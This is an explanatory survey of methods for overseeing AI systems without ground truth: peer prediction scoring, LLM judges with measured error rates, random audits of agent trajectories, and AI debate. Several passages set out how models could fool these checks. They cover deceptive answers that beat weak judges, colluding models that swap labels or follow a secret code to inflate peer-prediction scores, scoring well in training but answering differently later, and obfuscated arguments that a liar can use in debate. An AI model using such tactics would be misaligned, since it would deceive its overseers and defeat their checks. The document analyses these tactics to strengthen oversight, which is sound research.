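In tests with people on 490 items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped art professionals judge prices. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect classed a work as expensive when only about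 a quarter of them called it expensive.

Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule can fail when the available evidence is misleading, because the answer that best fits it may be false. It can also fail when respondents are wrong about what other people would think. Suppose 10% of people believe a false rumour about a medicine, but people predict on average that 5% do. The rumour is then surprisingly popular, so it is selected as true under the rule. Respondents who want a particular answer chosen can also deliberately underestimate its share in their predictions, so Prelec and colleagues suggest adding the truth serum's rewards when the topic is controversial. With more than two possible answers, several may be more popular than predicted, and choosing between them takes a more complicated calculation.

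If a panel consists of near-identical AI models and each can predict exactly how the others will vote, no answer is more popular than predicted, so the rule cannot be used to pick one.

### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One of them acts as the source, whose answer the method is evaluating, and another acts as the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

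log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the score is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers that probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. Every participant takes a turn as the source and as the target, and the method sums the scores over all targets and experts.

The expert first reads three earlier questions and the answers the source and target gave, so it can learn how the two are related. The program then feeds it the target's actual answer to the new question and records the probability the expert assigns to it, so the expert doesn't have to write out a prediction. The answers include the reasoning and are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning.

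Qiu and colleagues expect honest, well-informed answers to score best because they reveal the most about the state of the world, which other participants' answers also depend on. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong is less able to guess what the solver wrote.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Under this assumption, it is again a Nash equilibrium for participants to answer honestly and experts to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof shows that a participant's average score in equilibrium equals the mutual information between its answers and the others', which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. Distorting an answer can reduce that information but can't increase it.

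That improves on the product-review scheme. If every reviewer says "good" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest reviewers average −0.63. Saying "good" is also each reviewer's best response when all the others do, so the scheme has a dishonest equilibrium that scores higher than honesty. Miller and colleagues also describe a version in which the reviewers' payments come from one another, so they can't all profit from colluding. Under Qiu and colleagues' score, participants who always give the same answer earn nothing in equilibrium, because the expert can predict that answer without reading the source's answer.

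### When the models don't share a prior

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and consider it the biggest obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. Their second theorem replaces it with three conditions:

- **Bounded variation.** Learning one participant's answer can't change the probability of another's by more than a fixed factor, and any two agents' probabilities for the same answer can't differ by more than a fixed factor. The logarithms of these factors are I₀ and L₀.
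- **One population.** The priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from the same distribution.
- **Large numbers.** The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, honest reporting is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying. Intuitively, a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar beliefs stops working when there are many experts with different beliefs.

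This requires large numbers of participants and experts. Suppose both factors are about 2.7, so that I₀ and L₀ are each 1, and there are four possible answers. To keep the gain from dishonesty below 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free-text answers of up to about 1,000 characters, an example from Qiu and colleagues, it requires about 1.6 million of each with the other settings unchanged. The experiments used a handful of each, with free-text answers. Smaller groups may still be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But it doesn't guarantee honesty in groups as small as those in the experiments.

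### Does the expert have to be honest?

The main text of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* states that experts need not be honest, but the caption of the diagram that explains the method says they are assumed to be honest, though possibly weak and easy to exploit. The first statement applies to the theorems, where experts are also players and earn the highest score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Their honesty is therefore part of the equilibrium and doesn't have to be assumed. The caption applies to the experiments, which didn't use that score. They used off-the-shelf small models as experts and treated them as trusted components, based on evidence that weaker models tend not to deceive.

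### The training experiment and the comparison with AI judges

The training experiment used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they tried to restore the accuracy without using the answer keys. Four copies of the original Llama model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

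This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

They also compared how well the two methods could tell honest participants from ones instructed to give false but convincing answers. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was between 5 and 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap widened. Deceptive instructions are a crude substitute for a model with its own reasons to deceive, so they repeated the test with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and found the same trend.

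Qiu and colleagues explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from the informant, but one who can't has to rely on the informant's report, which helps a lot if it is true and does a lot of damage if it is false.

The results are less favourable when the task is to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. These are the correlations between the scores and whether an answer was correct, for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

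| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that a correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label is naturally low, and that averaging over whole fields gives a correlation of 0.50. That could explain why the values are small, but not why two are negative. The averaged results also vary widely by subject, with a correlation of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in science and mathematics.

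### Relabelled answers and secret codes

Even if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, a group of models may reach a different one. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms*, an online introduction to such schemes, describes a peer prediction game about colours that also has an equilibrium where everyone reports "blue" whatever they saw, and another where everyone reports the opposite of what they saw.

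Under Qiu and colleagues' score, always saying "blue" scores zero, but consistently reversing answers isn't penalised. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions whose true answers are evenly split, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors. They agree on 68% of the questions, and an expert with ideal knowledge gives each an average score of 0.07. If both models swap yes and no, they are right only 20% of the time but still agree on 68% of the questions. Once the expert has learned to expect swapped answers, each model again averages 0.07. Honesty therefore has the highest score of any equilibrium, but any one-to-one relabelling of the honest answers ties with it, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the answers are called.

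This is the same mirror image as in the three-judge formula, and an outside fact about even a few answers would rule out a swap of yes and no. Deliberati suggests another remedy, which is to include one participant whom everybody knows to be scrupulously honest. Anybody whose score depends on that participant's answers then does best by being honest too.

Models could also score higher than they would by answering honestly. Suppose the same two models answer yes whenever a question has an even number of letters, and no otherwise. Their answers now always match. An expert who has noticed this, but hasn't worked out the rule, raises its probability for the other model's answer from 50% to 100% after reading the source's answer. This gives a score of ln 2, or 0.69, which is ten times the score for honest answers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it considers only dishonest strategies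 in which a participant transforms its own honest answer. An expert that discovered the rule would give a score of zero, since it could predict the answer from the question alone. But the method's main attraction is that the expert can be much weaker than the participants, and a weak expert is more likely to miss the rule.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive on their own, and they leave guarantees against collusion to future research. They also tested groups of four copies of a model, varying the number of deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deception when two or three copies were deceiving. With a 360-million-parameter expert, it still favoured the honest participants when two were deceiving, and the results were mixed when three were.

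### Honest reports of a shared mistake

In all of these theorems, an honest answer is one that matches the participant's belief. Several models often learn the same misconception from the same data, and their honest reports will repeat it. Each report then helps the expert predict the others, so the scheme rewards the misconception.

The shared prior makes this worse. Models trained on similar text are more likely to have similar beliefs about how others will answer, which brings them closer to the conditions of the first theorem, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes. A more varied group would share fewer mistakes but be further from a common prior, and the second theorem then requires a very large group.

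A model that knows better than its peers may also have a reason to hide what it knows. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel rewards the economist for predicting their verdicts, the economist benefits from reporting that guess even when disagreeing with it. Miller and colleagues compare this to an economic model of yes-men, in which an employee has one piece of evidence about a decision and another about what the boss will think of it. In that case, no scoring rule can extract the evidence about the decision without also extracting the evidence about the boss's opinion. They recommend asking separately about everything that could help predict the next report, for instance by having each reviewer judge a proposal from the perspective of each discipline.

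An advanced model among weaker ones is in the economist's position. It may be able to identify both the correct answer and the wrong answer its peers will give, and the wrong answer is more useful for predicting theirs. Qiu and colleagues would presumably reply that a full and correct line of reasoning helps the expert see where others are likely to make mistakes. That may be true for some mathematics problems. But an answer that gives only an argument for the popular mistake would often help the expert more, and a human simulator would give that same answer.

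There is no reward for honesty on questions the peers know nothing about. Their answers are then unrelated to the truth, so a true answer is no more help in predicting them than a false one. The incentive to be honest is therefore weakest on questions that only the most capable model can answer.

### An incentive is not a measurement

Even if every assumption holds, the theorems describe what participants would do if they were trying to maximise their scores and expected the others to be honest. Neither the theorems nor the scores show whether a particular model is trying to maximise its score. A model with some other aim might accept a low score, or score well during training and answer differently later.

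Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that from the theory alone, one would expect the evaluation to work only on models trained on the peer prediction reward. They use it more widely because training ordinary models on the reward barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that these models already give much the kind of answers the reward favors. The training experiment doesn't close the gap either, because three of the four participants were honest by default and the damaged model learned from a fixed set of their answers. The experiment shows that high-scoring answers were more often true, but not that a model left to optimize for the score would learn to answer honestly.

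A scheme can create an incentive to be honest without revealing who is honest. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(T | S) / Pr(T) = Pr(S | T) / Pr(S)

where S and T are the two participants' answers. The logarithm of the left side is one participant's score, and the logarithm of the right side is the other's. If two participants are scored only against each other by an expert whose probabilities are consistent, they therefore get exactly the same score on every question, even if one is honest and the other is lying. The liar could expect to raise both scores by becoming honest, so the incentive is real. But an observer who sees the scores can't tell which of the two is the liar.

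Real experts don't have perfectly consistent probabilities, and their inconsistencies probably explain why the method can separate two participants in practice. When one copy of a model answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models were used as the expert and the participants. Size didn't determine the result. A 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model more often than not, while a 360-million-parameter expert favoured the honest copy on 79% of questions.

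With more participants, a consistent expert gives the highest scores to the answers that best fit the rest of the group's. Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method might simply reward similarity to an honest majority. They used participants from different model families, and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found the same advantage for weak experts. This is good evidence that similarity isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether honest answers will score higher in a new group where nobody knows how many participants are deceptive.

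The tests with four copies show that scores can reward honesty even when they don't reliably measure it. With the 360-million-parameter expert, a deceptive participant would on the whole have raised its own score by becoming honest. This was true even in the groups with three deceivers, where the scores didn't reliably show who was honest.

Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several models as experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible because results vary a lot from one expert to another, but it requires some ground truth, which the method was designed to do without. It also assumes that the chosen expert will still work well on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

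## Trusted labels and judges with known error rates

The known answers that Qiu and colleagues use to choose an expert can also show how often a judge errs. Knowing these error rates makes it possible to correct the judge's verdicts on unchecked answers. A calibrated judge is one whose error rates have been measured, or at least bounded, against trusted labels.

### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a large batch of answers as wrong. On labelled answers, it flagged 90% of the wrong ones and passed 85% of the right ones. If those rates also hold for the new batch, the flags consist of 90% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. With θ for the share of answers that are wrong,

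0.30 = 0.90θ + 0.15(1 − θ)

which gives θ = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. In a batch of 100 answers, the 20 wrong ones produce 18 flags and the 80 right ones produce 12. For a flag rate p, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the same steps give

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. The formula works with a single judge, so it needs no assumption about how different judges' errors are related.

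*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 1.3 points. With a judge that catches 60% of wrong answers and passes 50% of right ones, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

Sampling error in the measured rates also matters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the estimate as

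[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the labelled set. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the estimate of 20% is uncertain by about 7.7 points either way. Nearly all of that comes from the specificity, because most of the batch consists of right answers. The paper's rule for dividing up the labels would put about three quarters of them on right answers, which reduces the uncertainty to 6.6 points.

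An overseer who ignored the judge and labelled 200 random answers from the batch would do better still, with an uncertainty of 5.5 points. The paper's analysis implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected verdicts to be more precise than the labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, was good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges, and on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

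### When the error rates are only bounds

A labelled sample may justify only the claim that the judge catches at least 90% of wrong answers and passes at least 85% of right ones. The flag rate of 30% then limits θ from both sides. The flags include at least 90% of the wrong answers, so 0.90θ can't exceed 0.30, and θ is at most 33.3%. They include at most all of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, so

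0.30 ≤ θ + 0.15(1 − θ)

and θ is at least 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. If a and b are the lowest possible sensitivity and specificity, the general formula of Chen and colleagues is

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The prevalence is 33.3% if the judge catches exactly 90% of wrong answers and never flags a right one. It is 17.6% if the judge catches every wrong answer and flags 15% of the right ones. Every value in between is possible too, so no cleverer calculation could narrow the interval without more information.

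With several judges, the overseer can calculate an interval for each and keep the values that lie in all of them. This is valid no matter how strongly the judges' errors depend on one another, because each interval uses only one judge's flag rate and error rates.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 responses, of which experts had found 65.0% to be toxic. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all old models. To allow for sampling error, the researchers used lower confidence limits for the judges' sensitivities and specificities. GPT-4's verdicts gave an interval of 46.8% to 74.4% for the toxic share. The other two judges' intervals were wider and contained GPT-4's, so they didn't narrow the range. With only the number of votes for each response, and no record of which model cast them, the interval would have been 30.8% to 78.8%. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring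 the error rates on a separate sample from the one being judged, but they didn't do so here.

Constrained maximum likelihood combines such bounds with an estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from a small set of a model's responses labelled by both people and a judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They choose the model's failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the labels most probable, but restrict the judge's two rates to intervals calculated from the human labels. For example, if the judge caught 18 of 20 labelled failures, its estimated sensitivity must lie between about 78% and 94%. This prevents a few unlucky labels from producing an implausible estimate.

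In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that fitted separate rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels.

However, wrong constraints cause an error that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for constraints that fix the judge's rates at single values. They also show that the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of responses are failures, a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate causes 19 times as much error in the estimate as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity.

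### Whether the error rates carry over

All these calculations apply error rates from labelled answers to unlabelled ones. Suppose the new answers are more confusing, and the judge now passes only 75% of the right ones. If it still flags 30% of the batch, the share of wrong answers is

(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05/0.65

or about 7.7%. An overseer who doesn't know about the change will still report 20%. The bounds fail as well, since 7.7% lies outside the interval from 17.6% to 33.3%.

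A fall in sensitivity is more dangerous, because it hides mistakes. If the judge still passes 85% of right answers but now catches only 50% of wrong ones, a flag rate of 30% means 43% of the answers are wrong, while the overseer will again report 20%.

A single judge's flag rate will seldom reveal such a change. The corrected estimate falls outside the possible range of 0% to 100% only if the flag rate is below 15% or above 90%. The interval from the bounds always contains the flag rate, so it can never be empty. With two judges, flag rates that are far enough apart can produce a contradiction, as in Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues' alarm.

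Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled data also hold for the data they want to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to find similar items in different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. On labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these error rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of items from two human reviewers, so they assumed the same error rates for those pairs, which they called "a plausible but untested assumption".

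### Covariate shift and label shift

Statisticians call a difference between the labelled data and the new data a distribution shift. Two assumptions about it are common. Under label shift, the mix of true labels changes, but items with the same true label look the same as before. In an outbreak, for example, more people are ill, but the illness may cause the same symptoms as before. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, users may ask a model more medical questions than before, while its chance of answering each kind of question correctly stays the same.

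The choice can change the estimate a lot. Suppose half of the labelled answers were wrong, so that the judge flagged 52.5% of them. In the new batch it flags 30%. If the verdict is the only input, the same data give three different estimates:

| What stays the same | Estimated share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity (label shift) | 20% |
| The difference between the flag rate and the share of wrong answers | 27.5% |
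| The chance that a flagged answer is wrong, and that a passed one is (covariate shift) | 33% |

The middle row is the basis of prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on labelled items to its score on the new ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that this method becomes biased when the share of right answers changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, while the standard correction remains unbiased.

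In an experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the paper's method, which learns how the judge's scores relate to true quality, was off by up to 14 points when the labelled set had a different mix from the new data, while the standard correction was off by less than 1 point on average. When the mixes matched, the paper's method had less than a third of the correction's typical error.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy correctly under every kind of shift between the labelled and new data, even with full knowledge of the labelled data and unlimited unlabelled new data. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for every new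 input. So estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. If a classifier is right on 80% of labelled items, they find the confidence level that 80% of those items exceed. If only 65% of the new items exceed it, they estimate the new accuracy at 65%. Across many image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on the new items as on the labelled ones, and they point out that it must fail under some shifts. For example, it fails when a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject.

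Covariate shift requires the relationship between inputs and correct labels to stay the same, which is plausible for AI answers because the full text of a question and answer usually determines whether the answer is right. It also requires every kind of new input to have occurred among the labelled ones. If the new questions are harder than any that people have labelled, the labelled data can't show how the judge performs on them.

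### Errors that depend on what an agent did

A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it assesses. An AI agent completes a task through a series of actions, called a trajectory, and a judge reads the trajectory to decide whether the agent succeeded. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed agents that use websites. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest group. An agent that tends to take more steps would therefore receive too little credit, even if its identity were hidden from the judge.

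Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting error exactly. Here a positive item is a success, so the sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge recognises. Suppose an overseer has measured an average sensitivity s₀ and specificity t₀, but the judge's rates for a particular agent are s and t. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the standard correction will be off by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

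Suppose the judge's measured sensitivity is 80% and its measured specificity is 90%. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks but produces long trajectories, and the judge recognises only half of its successes. Agent B succeeds on 50% of tasks and produces short trajectories, and the judge recognises 85% of its successes. The specificity is 90% for both agents. Correcting with the measured rates gives an estimated success rate of 34% for A and 54% for B, so the worse agent appears much better.

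Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If the judge recognises 40% of successes in long trajectories, and repeated verdicts on the same trajectory vary at random, a majority of three verdicts recognises only 35% of them.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, the standard correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and its average error for one agent was 24.5 points. The correction used the exact average error rates, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

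Measuring separate error rates for each kind of trajectory solves the problem in principle but requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, the kinds that had enough labels for an estimate covered only 21% of the new trajectories. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points.

### Random audits

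Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits instead. A model predicts the chance that each episode succeeded, using the judge's verdict and features of the trajectory. People then label a random sample of the episodes. Each episode contributes its prediction to the average, and an audited episode also contributes

(human label − prediction) / probability of an audit

Suppose an episode failed, the prediction was an 80% chance of success, and the probability of an audit is 10%. The episode contributes 0.8 if nobody audits it and 0.8 − 0.8/0.1 = −7.2 if somebody does. Its expected contribution is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 0, the correct value for a failure. The same cancellation happens for any prediction that doesn't use the episode's own human label. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

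In the four-agent test, random audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. In the test with 48 kinds of trajectory, auditing 12% of the new episodes gave a typical error of about 2 points, however few labels were used to calibrate the judge. Most of the data were simulated, so Ameur and colleagues want tests with real agents and live judges.

The audits can focus on doubtful cases, as long as every episode has a known chance of selection above zero. People can also select the episodes after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which ones they will check. But an overseer who looks at the results repeatedly and stops when they seem decisive needs a wider interval. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every episode, every interval contained the true success rate in only 54% of simulated runs. With intervals designed for repeated checking,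 this rose to 99.5%.

Random audits remove the need to assume that error rates measured on other data still apply, because people choose the audit sample at random from the data being evaluated. They still require the assumption that the human labels are correct.

### When a ranking needs less than a score

An overseer may only need to know which of several models is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, show that a judge with unknown error rates can be enough for this, provided that there are only two grades, the judge has the same error rates for every model, and it does better than chance. The formula for the flag rate explains why:

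p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

If q₀ and q₁ are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, a model with more wrong answers always gets more flags, so the overseer can rank the models by their flags without knowing how many of their answers are wrong. If judges may treat their own answers differently, the overseer can still recover the ranking with at least two judges and four models.

With three or more grades, the same assumptions are no longer enough in general. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3. It may be accurate, or it may be harsh, marking half of the true 2s as 1 and half of the true 3s as 2:

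| | Answers graded 1 / 2 / 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if it is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 / 50 / 10 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| Model B | 50 / 25 / 25 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

If the judge is harsh, model A's true grades are 80 twos and 20 threes, and model B's are 50 ones and 50 threes. Both possible judges treat the two models alike, but which model is better depends on which judge graded them. Grading more answers wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict the same grades.

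Vossler and colleagues propose calculating the ranking under a range of assumptions about the judges to see whether it changes. When they allowed judges' error rates to differ widely between models, the rankings hardly changed on three of five benchmarks but changed considerably on the other two. One of those two was MMLU Pro, where the true grades were either right or wrong, so having only two grades doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking if a judge's error rates differ between models. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a reason to expect such differences.

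### Judging a model as good as the judge

The assumption of equal error rates is especially doubtful when the judge is weaker than the models it assesses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more. Model B gets the same 70 right and 25 more. Model A matches the judge on 90 questions, the 70 that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong. Model B matches it on 75, the same 70 and the 5 that both got wrong. Model B is more accurate but gets the lower score because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes.

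Trusted labels can correct this, and the judge then serves to reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues calculate the largest possible saving. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. Their main theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, this can't exceed 2. So the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, whatever statistical method the overseer uses.

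Suppose a model and a judge each answer 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrongly, and never the same ones. The judge disputes 20 of the model's answers and is wrong about half of them. Here ρ² is 0.44, so each label used with the judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it. If five of their ten mistakes are shared instead, the judge misses five of the model's errors and wrongly disputes five correct answers, and each label is as informative as only 1.25.

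The savings were even smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than a factor of two only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The limit may not apply to a judge that can check answers better than the model can produce them, but its greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a large saving. In the example at the start of this section, 86% of the judge's verdicts and 80% of the model's answers are right. If the overseer labels 200 random answers from the batch, adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the uncertainty from 5.5 points to 4.2, about as much as 145 more labels would.

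### Where trusted labels run out

Enough money will buy trusted labels for formal proofs or school mathematics, but paying more experts may not produce correct labels for a research plan, or for whether a model's report includes all the information the model has.

Labels that share the judge's mistakes are worse than none, because they make the judge look accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 research plans are flawed, 20 obviously and 20 subtly, and both the experts and the judge notice only the obvious flaws. Measured against the experts' labels, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, so the corrected estimate is that 20% of the plans are flawed, instead of the true 40%. A random audit by the same experts would also give 20%, and auditing more plans would reduce the uncertainty without correcting the error.

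Some of the answers become known later, but usually for a biased sample. If a laboratory carries out only the plans that the judge approves, it never learns how many of the rejected plans would have worked. By the time the results arrive, the laboratory may also be using a newer model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

The remaining option is to measure a judge's error rates on tasks that people can check and assume that they are the same on tasks that people can't. The judge's sensitivity is probably lower on the unchecked tasks, because the mistakes that people can confirm tend to be easier for both people and judges to notice.

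An overseer can allow for this by working out how bad the judge would have to be for a conclusion to fail. If the judge flags 30% of answers, at most half of the answers are wrong as long as it catches at least 60% of the wrong ones. Assuming at least 60% is easier to defend than assuming exactly 90%, but it still needs support other than the judge's record on questions that people can check.

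## Trusted referees: debate and chains of AI oversight

People who can't check a whole research plan may still be able to check one small step of it. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing their disagreement until they reach a step a judge can settle. The judge only has to be right about that step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, with the judge's verdict as the reward. They hope honesty will be the winning strategy, which depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

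### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to back this up with a count for each half of the range, and gives 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 10, so he disputes that count. Alice splits the upper half again, Bob again picks the part where she is wrong, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, say 91. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and check whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. For the primes below a billion, 30 splits would be enough.

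Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for a judge that is a computer program with limited running time. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that a false answer can always be traced to a false step, and that the judge applies the rules correctly to that step. A single mistake by the judge can let a false answer win. If the judge believes that 91 is prime, Alice wins with her claim of 26, and an honest debater who says 25 can lose to an opponent who steers the argument to 91. So debate still needs a trusted source of truth, but for the small steps rather than the whole question.

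Irving and colleagues worry about this too. They write that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that some conclusions rest on many pieces of evidence that have to be weighed together, while a debate follows a single line of argument. Their experiment avoided both problems. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and nothing similar stops them from lying when they argue about a research plan.

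### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters also have limited computing power, which a liar can exploit. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take too long for any computer. Bob has to guess which range to dispute, and guess again each time Alice divides it further.

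This is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. The judge can't rule against every argument in which Bob fails to find a flaw, because Bob will also fail to find one when the argument is sound.

One solution is to have the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, with this approach, an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a liar with vastly more. But writing everything out loses much of the efficiency of focusing on one disputed step.

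In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now says how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one of the claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her score rises by the size of his error if she is right and falls by the same amount if she is wrong.

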